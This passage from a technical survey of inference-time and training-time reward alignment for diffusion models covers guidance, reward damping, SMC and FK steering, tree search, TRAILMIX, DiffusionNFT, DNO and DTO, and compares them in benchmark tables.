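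VaLoP raised the target reward more than DPS and StitchVM did in all nine combinations of three generators and three rewards. The margin was smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where HPSv2 rose from 0.298 to 0.328 with VaLoP and to 0.320 with DPS. Most of the benefit came from the correction. In a test with one seed, StitchVM's gradient at z_t gave an HPSv2 score of 0.358, the gradient at z_s without the correction gave 0.365, and the full method gave 0.382.

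The same approach can steer robots, with the reward coming from a critic that scores actions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, VaLoP-Fast raised a frozen policy's success rate from 61.4% to 67.0%. The best earlier guidance methods reached 65.7%.

A better gradient does not prevent over-optimisation. When Kim used VaLoP to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the CLIP score, that score rose from 28.8 to 36.0, but HPSv2 fell from 0.286 to 0.266 and PickScore fell from 22.65 to 22.08. In another test, raising the guidance strength from 150 to 400 increased HPSv2 only from 0.428 to 0.437, while ImageReward fell from 1.526 to 1.438.

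### Over-optimisation with a known reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi show that guidance can over-optimise even when the reward is simple and exactly known, so flaws in the reward model need not be the cause of such results. In their example, the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a target point a. With λ = 1/α, the reward-tilted distribution is also Gaussian. Its variance is σ²/(1 + 2λσ²), and its mean lies a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way from μ to a.

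Exact guidance needs the gradient of the soft value. Practical methods use the rollout estimate instead, with k random completions that the paper calls particles. With a single completion, the logarithm and exponential cancel, so the estimate is just that completion's reward. For a smooth reward like this one, the gradient then averages to that of the plain value. If the steps are small and each uses fresh completions, the random errors average out over the run, but the difference between the plain and soft values remains.

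The table shows the outcome for λσ² = 1. The last row uses a smaller λ, chosen to give the correct variance.

| Guidance | Distance the mean moves from μ towards a | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 67% | 0.33σ² |
| One completion per step | 108% | 0.14σ² |
| One completion per step, λσ² = 0.55 | 77% | 0.33σ² |

With one completion, the variance shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λσ²), here e⁻², and the mean overshoots the target. The plain value is calculated for ordinary denoising from then on, so each step's guidance doesn't account for the guidance that later steps add. Lowering λ throughout the run cannot correct both the mean and the variance.

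DPS would do the same here. The curvature of the reward does not affect the gradient when the compatible clean samples form a Gaussian, so DPS computes the gradient of the plain value exactly. VaLoP is also designed to estimate that gradient, which Kim acknowledges as a limitation. A better estimate of the plain value cannot remove this kind of over-optimisation.

Drawing more completions brings the estimate closer to the soft value, but very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the k-completion and one-completion results grows no faster than √(log k). Going from 8 to 4,096 completions only doubles that bound.

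Their remedy, reward damping, weakens the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain. In the notation used here, it replaces λ with

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λ s_t²), where s_t² = σ²t²/(t² + (1 − t)²σ²).

Here s_t² is the variance of the clean samples compatible with z_t. If λ and σ are both 1, the strength is λ/3 at t = 1, λ/2 at t = 0.5 and λ at t = 0. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, using this strength turns the plain gradient into the soft one without extra computation. No such shortcut can work in general, because other researchers have proved that exact sampling from the tilted distribution is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

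Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, treating σ as a tunable setting. One reward measured the brightness of a circular region relative to the rest of the image. Undamped guidance brightened the region by removing a welder, while damped guidance kept the welder and still achieved a high reward. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, and damping preserved the color. With ImageReward, damping restored an archaeologist's missing brush. They judged damping at least as good as drawing eight completions, and it took 11 to 23 seconds per image instead of 37 to 76.

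This evidence consists of four images per setting, without scores. The test is also weak evidence about the shape of the schedule, because most of the damped runs used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, for which the formula gives a nearly constant strength of about 33 until t falls below 0.3. Guidance acted on only five steps, beginning near the start of the run. A constant strength of 33 might have worked just as well, but the undamped comparisons used strengths between 30 and 100, and usually 50 or more.

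### Choosing between distant modes

Guidance fails in a different way when the data have several separate peaks, or modes. Dandapanthula and Boffi show this with the earlier example of two equal bell curves, one on each side of zero, and a reward of −R below zero and 0 above it. Exact guidance would send a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of the samples above zero, but guidance from any finite number of completions leaves the share at one half, because the reward is flat on both sides and supplies no gradient.

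Best-of-n reaches the better side with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. With λR = 2, the tilted distribution again has 88% of its samples on the better side, and best-of-3 gives 87.5%. In a simulation, best-of-4 reached the better side 93.1% of the time, close to the predicted 93.75%. Because best-of-n's probability does not depend on λ, a large n can select more strongly than the tilted distribution.

The theorem covers methods that differentiate the reward itself. The covariance formula contains no derivative of the reward, and the plain value slopes towards the better side even though the reward is flat. A scorer trained on noisy samples could therefore provide a useful gradient where DPS provides none.

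A smooth reward also gives DPS-like methods some information, but it may not be enough. In another experiment, the data covered 18 squares of a checkerboard and the reward peaked at one point. The exact target had a total variance of 0.46. Samples guided with one completion had a variance of 1.93, and those guided with eight had 1.40, because many stayed in squares far from the peak. Guidance can concentrate samples too tightly within a mode without moving enough of them to the modes with high reward.

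Dandapanthula and Boffi also asked FLUX.1-dev for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and scored the images by a vision-language model's probability that the word was clearly legible. The average score was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with guidance and 0.83 with damped guidance. Choosing the best of 16 images raised these averages to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, respectively. Here the choice of starting noise mattered more than the guidance, although each result comes from only 20 generated images.

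### Text and other discrete data

A diffusion model for text changes a sample by replacing tokens, which are words or parts of words, so it cannot move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. For small enough steps, at most one token changes at a time. Uehara and colleagues show that exact guidance then multiplies the rate of each possible change by exp((V_new − V_old)/α), where V_old and V_new are the soft values before and after the change. This requires no derivatives, but a text with 128 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has up to 6.4 million possible changes per step.

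A common shortcut represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and treats the entries as continuous numbers, so that one backward pass can estimate the effect of every token change. Uehara and colleagues warn that this shortcut has no formal guarantee, because no valid text lies between two tokens.

The shortcut also requires choosing an input for the reward model. One option is to average the reward model's token embeddings at each hidden position, weighted by the probabilities that the diffusion model predicts. This keeps the input differentiable, but the average may not resemble any real token's embedding, much as an averaged image may be blurry. An earlier method, APS, gives the reward model randomly drawn tokens and applies the resulting gradient to the averaged embeddings. The gradient is therefore computed at one input and applied to another, which matters most when the predicted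 distribution is broad.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, mix the two inputs. Their method, EntRGi, uses

e = (1 − w) e_soft + w e_hard,

where e_soft is the averaged embedding, e_hard is the embedding of a drawn token, and w is the entropy of the distribution divided by its maximum. An uncertain position thus receives something close to a real token, and a confident one receives the average. Before revealing each few tokens, the method adjusts the predicted distributions with three gradient steps on the reward.

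Tejaswi and colleagues generated four answers per prompt with the 7-billion-parameter model Dream and kept the best. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, the average reward over three benchmarks was 4.02 with EntRGi, 3.90 with averaged embeddings, 3.53 with APS and 3.25 without guidance. A separate judge model gave all four methods similar scores, from 4.03 without guidance to 4.09 with EntRGi. Much of the gain may therefore be specific to the reward model. With more than four gradient steps, the judge's scores fell sharply.

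### Rewards without a gradient

When the reward has no gradient, as with a molecular simulation, a sampler can still estimate a slope by trying small random changes:

∇r(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ [(r(x + hε_i) − r(x − hε_i))/(2h)] ε_i,

where each ε_i is a random direction and h is a small number. Each direction provides only one slope, while a latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 entries. With 100 random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would typically be about 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement.

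*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) tested this approach with a reward for images that compress to small files. Its method, which combines guidance with selection among four candidates, reached 3.22 times the unguided reward but took 239 times as long as ordinary sampling. Selection among 40 candidates without gradients reached the same reward and took 46 times as long as ordinary sampling.

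The covariance formula is another option because it needs only the rewards of finished samples. The sampler could complete z_t many times and measure how the reward varies with the result, but this requires many rollouts at every step. A scorer trained on the simulation's outputs avoids those rollouts and has a gradient. Uehara and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate scorer can be useful. The sampler can use its gradient to propose promising next states, then choose among them with a more accurate value estimate that has no gradient.

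## Selecting among candidates during sampling

When a reward has no gradient, a sampler can still generate several candidates, score them and continue from the better ones. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives docking simulations, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, as an example of such a reward. Selection also works for text and other discrete data. Best-of-N selects only once, among finished samples. Selecting earlier can leave more compute for promising candidates, but it relies on scores of unfinished samples.

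### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a statistical method that moves a population of particles towards a target distribution in stages. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, apply it to diffusion models under the name Feynman-Kac (FK) steering. One round, from noise level t to a lower level s, has three steps:

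1. **Propose.** Each particle moves from z_t to z_s by ordinary stochastic denoising.
2. **Weight.** Each particle receives the weight exp((V̂_s(z_s) − V̂_t(z_t))/α), where V̂ is an estimate of the soft value.
3. **Resample.** The sampler draws a new population of the same size, with replacement, choosing each particle with probability proportional to its weight.

The estimate V̂ is usually the reward of the denoised estimate, but it can also come from random completions or from a noisy-state scorer such as StitchVM. The table shows one round with four particles and α = 0.5.

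| Particle | Estimate before | Estimate after | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | e^1.4 = 4.06 | 57% | 2.29 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | e^0 = 1.00 | 14% | 0.56 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | e^−0.6 = 0.55 | 8% | 0.31 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | e^0.4 = 1.49 | 21% | 0.84 |

A typical draw keeps two copies of A and one each of B and D, and drops C. Particle D has a lower estimate than B but a larger expected number of copies, because the previous round already favoured B for its estimate of 0.5 and counting that estimate again would reward B twice.

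The weights along a particle's full path multiply to exp((r(z_0) − V̂_1(z_1))/α). If the estimates at t = 1 differ between particles, the sampler must also weight the starting particles by exp(V̂_1/α). With that correction, the population approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, even if the intermediate estimates are poor. With only four particles, however, the sampler can easily discard the best candidates when the estimates are poor.

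*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts FK steering to flow models and allows either deterministic or stochastic steps. If every step is deterministic, copies of a particle stay identical, so resampling can only reduce the number of distinct samples.

Singhal and colleagues also tried weighting each particle by its highest estimated reward so far, with a final correction that divides out the earlier weights. Under this "max" rule, a particle that reaches the maximum reward early keeps a high weight, whereas weighting by gains gives it no further advantage because its reward can't increase. With four particles, the max rule raised the average GenEval score over all particles by 1.4 to 3.8 points on four Stable Diffusion models. But it also reduced diversity, and a particle whose early preview is scored too highly keeps its advantage until the end.

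The twisted diffusion sampler (TDS) adds gradient guidance to the proposals. As *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* describes it, TDS shifts the mean of each denoising step by σ²∇r(ẑ_0)/α and uses the weight

[p(z_s | z_t)/m(z_s | z_t)] exp((r(ẑ_0(z_s)) − r(ẑ_0(z_t)))/α),

where p is the pretrained step and m the guided one. The first factor corrects for the guidance: if guidance made a next state twice as likely, that state counts half as much. DAS, a variant of TDS, multiplies the reward by a factor that changes over the run, so that unreliable early scores have less influence. Both methods need reward gradients, so they do not suit black-box rewards.

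Guidance and selection can complement each other when gradients are available. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues obtained an ImageReward score of 0.67 in 20 seconds with guidance alone, 0.90 in 8 seconds with four-particle FK steering, and 1.29 in 55 seconds with both.

### Searching step by step

Li and colleagues introduced SVDD, which follows a single path. From the current state, it draws N possible next states, scores them and, in its greedy form, continues from the best. One version scores denoised estimates. Another trains a value network, which need not be differentiable, so it can use inputs such as molecular fingerprints (lists of a molecule's structural features).

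Choosing the best candidate at every step applies very strong selection. If scores never tie, the best of N draws differs from an ordinary draw by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 for N = 10. These divergences add up along the path, reaching about 1,400 over 1,000 steps, compared with 1.40 for choosing once among ten complete runs. These totals are upper bounds on the divergence between the finished samples, which can be smaller.

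*CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reduces this pressure by selecting less often. It runs N copies for a block of B steps, keeps the one with the best preview, and starts the next block from it. This is equivalent to greedy SVDD when B is 1 and to best-of-N when B covers the whole run. With 1,000 steps in blocks of 80, the total divergence for N = 10 would be about 18.

In their experiment with two-dimensional bell curves, SVDD's samples collapsed almost to a single point, with a variance of about 10⁻⁴. The researchers then rewarded images for compressing to small files, a measure with no gradient. Best-of-N multiplied the reward from ordinary sampling by 1.23, CoDe by 1.65 and SVDD by 1.83. Scores for how well the images matched their prompts fell to 99%, 95% and 88% of their original values, respectively.

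### Searching a tree

Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS), from Jain and colleagues, keeps the states from earlier runs and uses the rewards of finished samples to decide where to branch next. Each iteration works as follows:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root of the tree, move from state to state, choosing each next state with probability proportional to exp(V̂/α).
2. **Expand.** On reaching a state with room for another branch, draw a new next state from the pretrained model. States with more visits may have more branches.
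3. **Roll out.** Finish the sample by ordinary denoising and add every state along the way to the tree.
4. **Back up.** Score the finished sample and update the values of all the states that led to it, using the soft Bellman equation.

Suppose a state has two branches, whose finished samples have rewards of 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, its estimated soft value is 0.5 log((1 + e²)/2), or 0.72. Adding a third branch with a reward of 0 lowers the estimate to 0.57. The calculation doesn't use denoised estimates, so their blurriness cannot bias it. As the number of iterations grows, samples from the tree approach the reward-tilted distribution.

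DTS*, a variant for finding one good sample, always moves to the next state with the highest sum of value and exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for states with few visits, so one poor rollout does not permanently rule out a branch.

The table compares the compute needed for a run of T steps with N candidates. K is the number of intermediate scoring rounds, and M is the number of tree iterations. TRAILMIX, described below, extends FK steering with lookaheads of L steps.

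| Method | What it scores during the run | Denoiser calls | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | NT | N |
| FK steering | Usually denoised estimates | NT | N(K + 1) |
| SVDD | Denoised estimates or a learned value | About NT | About NT |
| CoDe | Denoised estimates | NT | NT/B |
| DTS | Finished samples | At most MT | M |
| TRAILMIX | Short lookaheads | NT + NKL | N(K + 1) |

With four candidates and 40 steps, best-of-N makes four reward calls, FK steering with five scoring rounds makes 24, and SVDD with denoised estimates makes about 160. If each call ran a one-minute simulation, the calls would add more to the runtime than the denoising. Reward calls also add to the runtime for images. Singh and colleagues report 267 seconds per image for best-of-N, 489 for CoDe and 1,399 for SVDD, although their text describes CoDe as faster than best-of-N. Tree search makes few reward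 calls, but each iteration depends on earlier results, which makes it harder to run in parallel.

### When early scores remove good candidates

A sampler cannot recover a candidate after dropping it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* measures the risk of losing good candidates this way, using eight independent runs per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the images that eventually passed GenEval, 53.7% ranked in the top four of eight when ImageReward scored their one-step previews after 10 of 100 steps, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

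TRAILMIX, the November 2026 method from the same paper, replaces the one-step preview with a lookahead of eight coarse denoising steps, which raised the share to 62.2%. By step 80, both kinds of preview reached about 68%. The images are nearly finished by then, so the remaining errors probably come mostly from disagreement between ImageReward and GenEval. Some errors are unavoidable because five successful images cannot all fit in the top four.

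Increasing TRAILMIX's lookahead from one step to eight, with everything else unchanged, raised its GenEval score from 54.4 to 56.3. Sixteen steps gave 55.6, so a more accurate lookahead does not always improve the final image.

Another remedy is to adapt the reward model. Yu and colleagues generated four images for each of 5,000 prompts on FLUX.1-dev and trained reward models to predict the final scores from previews. Their sampler prunes the weaker half of the candidates after each fifth of the run. With ImageReward as the selection criterion, the adapted model raised the average final score from 1.58 to 1.82. Because ImageReward also produced the final scores, the increase does not necessarily mean that the images were better.

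### When one ancestor takes over

Repeated resampling can leave a population descended from a single starting noise, even when the particles don't differ in quality. Drawing four times independently, with replacement, from four equally good particles keeps only 2.73 distinct ones on average, and the loss accumulates over the rounds. Systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, would keep all four, but it cannot prevent the loss when the weights are very unequal.

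TRAILMIX uses systematic resampling and adjusts the selection strength β, which corresponds to 1/α, for each prompt. At each checkpoint it finds the smallest β for which the weighted average of the lookahead rewards reaches a target, set to 1 for ImageReward. Suppose the first four lookaheads score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Their ordinary average is 0.8, and β = 1.05 raises the weighted average to 1. The best particle then has 42% of the weight, compared with 98% under the fixed β = 10 that FK steering uses.

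If the average already meets the target at the first checkpoint, β is zero and every particle survives. If no lookahead reaches the target, TRAILMIX chooses a finite strength from the mean and variance of the scores. At later checkpoints, it subtracts the score it has already applied to avoid counting the same early success twice.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an average of 1.95 of the four starting noises still had descendants at the end with adaptive strength, compared with 1.17 with β fixed at 10. The average score over three benchmarks was 56.1 with adaptive strength and between 54.0 and 54.5 with fixed strengths. Most of this advantage came from T2I-CompBench++. On GenEval, the best fixed strength did as well as adaptive strength.

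Very small populations limit such adjustments. With two particles, both final images shared an ancestor for 87% of prompts, and TRAILMIX scored 48.6 on GenEval, compared with 50.6 for best-of-2.

Yu and colleagues instead make the candidates more different from the start. Their method, Repel, compares image tokens across candidates during the first few steps and pushes a token away from its closest match if the two are very similar. Adding Repel to pruning raised HPSv2.1 from 0.334 to 0.341 and ImageReward from 1.58 to 1.60, but lowered PickScore from 23.63 to 23.56. Pushing too strongly lowers average image quality.

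Diversity matters most when the goal is a faithful set of samples instead of one good image. Jain and colleagues tested for it by steering a model of handwritten digits towards even numbers. TDS produced too many twos and too few fours. DTS came closest to the real distribution, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 0.007 after a million denoiser calls. FK steering was next best, at 0.027.

### When the starting population is poor

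Selection can only choose among candidates that the sampler generates. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* argues that SMC can need an impractical number of particles when good starting noises are rare, even if later guidance is good. The starting noise matters more for a nearly deterministic sampler, which largely fixes the result at the beginning, than for one that adds enough fresh noise to move a particle elsewhere later.

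An earlier remedy, Ψ-Sampler, improves the starting noise before denoising begins. It repeatedly proposes a small change, using the gradient of the reward on the denoised estimate, and accepts or rejects it so that better-scoring noises become more common. But small changes can leave it stuck, because a picture with two of four objects in the right places may have to score lower before it can improve.

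Parallel tempering, which the paper introduced for this purpose in May 2026 as PATHS, runs several such searches at different temperatures. At temperature T, the search divides the reward by αT instead of α, so a hot search moves more freely between distant possibilities. At regular intervals, neighbouring searches may swap their noises. For a colder search at T_1 with reward r_1 and a hotter one at T_2 with reward r_2, the swap probability is

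min(1, exp[(1/T_1 − 1/T_2)(r_2 − r_1)/α]).

With temperatures of 1 and 2 and α = 0.1, a hot search at a reward of 0.9 always swaps with a cold one at 0.4. If the rewards are reversed, they swap with a probability of 8%. High-reward candidates therefore tend to move to the coldest search, which supplies the starting particles for SMC. The swaps need only reward values, but the small changes in PATHS use gradients.

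In a test on FLUX.1-schnell, each method had 1,000 reward evaluations, and the prompts asked for specific numbers of objects. The average counting error was 1.34 with PATHS, 1.61 with the best of four independent searches, 1.79 with DAS and 2.08 with TDS. On the harder half of the prompts, PATHS had an error of 1.73, compared with 2.46 for the independent searches. On the easier half, PATHS did worse, with an error of 0.96 compared with 0.76. The test used only 60 prompts. It also did not include ordinary best-of-N, so it does not show whether using the same compute to generate more finished images would have worked better.

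### Comparisons with best-of-N

Singhal and colleagues found that FK steering with four particles beat best-of-4 on GenEval for all four models they tested, by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. TRAILMIX used nearly the same settings and found that best-of-4 beat FK steering on both models it tested. The table gives the TRAILMIX results, with ImageReward as the selection criterion. A language model assigned the rare-object scores, which cover prompts with unusual combinations of objects. Each denoising step takes two denoiser passes because of classifier-free guidance.

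| Method | GenEval, SD 1.4 | Rare objects, SD 1.4 | GenEval, SDXL | Rare objects, SDXL | Denoiser passes | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 45.3 | 37.0 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| SVDD | 47.5 | 44.1 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
| FK steering | 53.0 | 46.2 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| Progressive pruning | 53.8 | 52.9 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 800 | 14 |
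| DTS* | 52.2 | 51.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 916 | 5 |
| TRAILMIX | 56.3 | 57.6 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |
| Best-of-8 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |

The gap between FK steering and best-of-4 is at most 2.2 points in either paper, which is within the likely random variation for one image per prompt. The results suggest that the two methods perform about equally well on these prompts. SVDD is clearly worse. It uses its whole budget to choose between similar next states by their previews and ends with one image, whereas best-of-4 chooses among four finished images that the reward model can score properly.

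Selection during sampling also performs poorly on newer flow models. Yu and colleagues gave each method the compute needed to generate six complete images with FLUX.1-dev. The table shows each method's average final reward when that same reward was used for selection.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.303 | 22.61 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.321 | 23.26 | 1.39 |
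| FK steering, stochastic | 0.313 | 22.71 | 1.34 |
| FK steering, deterministic with duplicates removed | 0.316 | 23.19 | 1.33 |
| Best next state at five points, stochastic | 0.312 | 22.84 | 1.34 |
| Pruning with Repel and adapted reward models | 0.331 | 23.35 | 1.68 |

Stochastic sampling is part of the problem because it lowers image quality on this model. Pruning works with deterministic sampling, and because it repeatedly halves the number of candidates, it can start with about 15 using the compute needed for six complete images. The extra starting points provide the variety that would otherwise come from fresh noise.

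Sequential selection helps most clearly when the desired outcome is rare but recognisable early. Singhal and colleagues tested this by steering a text model towards toxic language, as a way of finding harmful behaviour before release. Without steering, 0.3% of the model's samples were toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 3.7%, and FK steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. A separate classifier gave 10.8% and 48.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the classifier used for steering. Repeated selection can build up an unlikely result in stages, whereas best-of-8 only chooses among eight finished samples. But FK steering scored its particles about 50 times during each run, so the two methods used the same amount of denoising but not the same amount of scoring.

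Tree search needs a larger budget to work well. Jain and colleagues report that DTS* matched best-of-N on image and text tasks with up to five times less compute, in experiments with as many as 100,000 denoiser calls per image prompt. In the four-image comparison above, DTS* completed only five samples, too few to estimate reliably which branches were good. With the aesthetic score as the reward, FK steering reached higher scores than DTS* at every budget, but its images no longer matched their prompts.

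TRAILMIX does 16% more denoising than best-of-4, but its advantage is larger than that difference would explain, and on rare combinations of objects it also beat best-of-8. With 16 particles, it matched the GenEval scores that FK steering and best-of-N reached with 64. Its lead depends on the setup, however. When the number of denoising steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was halved, it scored 54.6 on GenEval, against 54.9 for best-of-4.

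The choice of reward model had a similarly large effect. Replacing ImageReward with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on SDXL raised the GenEval score of best-of-4, which compares only finished images, from 63.0 to 68.3. This was most of the gain that TRAILMIX had achieved with ImageReward by selecting during sampling, where it scored 69.4. TRAILMIX with Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.8.

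## Methods that judge only the finished sample

Many alignment methods score unfinished samples, and errors in those scores cause much of their difficulty. Others avoid these errors by scoring only finished samples. DiffusionNFT, one such method, trains faster than Flow-GRPO, and other methods of this kind reach high rewards by repeatedly adjusting the noise or the denoising steps used to generate a single image.

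### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, turn reinforcement learning into something close to ordinary diffusion training. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt, typically 24, and keep only the finished images.
2. Score each image. Subtract the group's average score, divide by a scale constant and clip the result to between −1 and 1. Call this number w.
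3. Add fresh noise to each finished image at the noise levels the sampler uses.
4. Train the model towards images with positive w and away from images with negative w.
5. Move the weights of the generating model part of the way towards the newly trained ones.

Let v = ε − z_0 be the usual training target, v_old the prediction of the model that generated the images, and v_θ the prediction of the model in training. The method defines two mirror-image predictions,

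v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ,

and minimises

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²,

where r = (1 + w)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Expanding the squares shows that this equals

β² ‖v_θ − v_old − (w/β)(v − v_old)‖²

plus a term that does not depend on v_θ. The target is therefore the old prediction, shifted towards a good image or away from a bad one. An average image, with w = 0, holds the model where it was.

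### Training without crediting the sampler's steps

In the two-outcome example, suppose a run strays to z = −0.8 and then ends at +1. Flow-GRPO would reinforce the wrong turn. DiffusionNFT discards the path and adds new noise to the finished +1. The new noise may produce z = −0.8 again, but the training target from there points to +1, as in Diffusion-DPO.

The model still learns something specific to each noise level. Many finished images could have produced the same z_t, so the network learns the average of their targets. Since v = (z_t − z_0)/t, the average shift is −(2/(βt)) Cov[z_0, r | z_t]. The covariance formula for the value gradient turns this into

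v_θ = v_old − (2/β) (t/(1 − t)) ∇U_t(z_t),

where U_t is the plain value of z_t with r as the reward. This has the same form as the ideal velocity, with the plain value in place of the soft one. With enough data, DiffusionNFT learns the direction of increasing value at every noise level without computing a value.

The plain value can overshoot, as it does in guidance. This may help explain why training became unstable when Zheng and colleagues completely replaced the generating model's weights after each iteration. Blending the old and new weights made training slower but more stable.

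The bad images were essential, because rewards collapsed almost immediately without the v⁻ term. Training also collapsed when the loss gave more weight to low noise levels, while giving more weight to high ones improved stability.

### The comparison with Flow-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. Only the Flow-GRPO run used classifier-free guidance. The table shows a closer comparison, in which both methods started from the model without guidance.

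| Training reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Iterations | DiffusionNFT | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.97 | 4,000 | 0.98 | 1,000 |
| Text rendering | 0.12 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 150 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 23.62 | 4,000 | 24.03 | 2,000 |

The final scores are close, so the main benefit is speed. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT needed between a third and a twenty-fifth of Flow-GRPO's running time. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also describes methods that train on noised copies of finished samples as significantly faster than Flow-GRPO and related methods.

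The comparison does not show how much of the speed comes from not having to assign credit to individual steps. DiffusionNFT can use any sampler, and Zheng and colleagues chose an accurate deterministic one. Results were worse, especially on PickScore, when they generated the training images with a stochastic sampler instead.

The method also does not prevent over-optimisation. After training on GenEval alone, the model's PickScore was 21.92, below the 22.34 that the pretrained model reaches with classifier-free guidance. A model trained on five rewards did better, scoring 0.94 on GenEval and 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not one of the five. The pretrained model with guidance scored 0.63 and 0.85. Training on the five rewards required a hand-designed sequence of stages. The loss above keeps the model close only to its own recent versions, so *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) adds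 a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained model.

### Optimising the noise behind one image

When the model is frozen, a finished image is a function M(z) of the noise z that goes into the sampler. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DNO, which searches for the noise that maximises the reward r(M(z)). DNO generates an image, scores it, backpropagates the reward through all the denoising steps, adjusts the noise and repeats. DRaFT uses a similar gradient to change the model's weights, whereas DNO has to repeat its search for every image.

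DNO can adjust only the starting noise when the sampler is deterministic, but with a stochastic sampler it can also adjust the noise added at each step. Tang and colleagues found that adjusting all of this noise raised the reward faster.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three minutes of DNO raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes, and DDPO reached 7.18 after about 56 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. Fewer denoising steps make each round faster, so in one minute DNO reached 6.77 with 20 steps but only 5.75 with 50.

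If the reward has no gradient, DNO can estimate one by changing the noise slightly, generating nearby images and comparing their rewards. The reward model then scores only images that the generator can produce. This worked better than adding noise to the pixels, which gives the reward model unnatural inputs. *DDNO* extends noise optimisation to discrete data, including text, by adjusting the probabilities with which the sampler draws its initial noise.

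### Optimising the denoising steps directly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid backpropagating through the denoiser. Their method, DTO, treats the network's prediction at each step as a variable that it can change freely. For a flow model with equal steps, the finished latent is

z_0 = z_1 − Δ Σ v_t,

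so the gradient of the reward with respect to every v_t is the same vector, −Δ ∇r(z_0). Computing it requires a backward pass through the reward model and the decoder only.

By itself, this update would change the finished latent in the same direction as editing it directly. DTO therefore runs the sampler again and blends each adjusted prediction with a new one from the network. The weight on the adjusted prediction rises from 0 to about 0.5 over the first half of the run, then is 1 for the second half. DTO repeats the procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

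The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the reward. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 × 100 | VQAScore | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.48 | 70.36 | 0.015 | 1.3 |
| Best-of-10 | 27.48 | 76.92 | 0.565 | 6.3 |
| Best-of-20 | 28.14 | 78.01 | 0.643 | About 17 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 76.66 | 0.591 | 427 |
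| DTO | 40.75 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 16.7 |

The paper describes DTO as ten times as fast as DNO, but these timings make it about 26 times as fast.

DTO's lead over best-of-20 is very large on HPSv2 and modest on the other scores, so much of the extra reward is probably specific to HPSv2. The pattern was the same with Stable Diffusion 3, where DTO raised HPSv2 to 43.78, compared with 32.07 for best-of-10, but their ImageReward scores of 1.289 and 1.269 did not differ significantly. Two annotators still rated DTO's images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 somewhat higher, giving them an average of 3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.33 for DNO, 3.31 for best-of-10 and 3.00 for the pretrained model.

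Without blending, HPSv2 rose further, to 44.49, but ImageReward fell to −0.038 and the images became visibly noisier. The early steps mattered most here too. Adjusting only the first half of the predictions gave an HPSv2 score of 36.65, while adjusting only the second half gave 24.25, barely above the pretrained model.

### MIRA's account of over-optimisation

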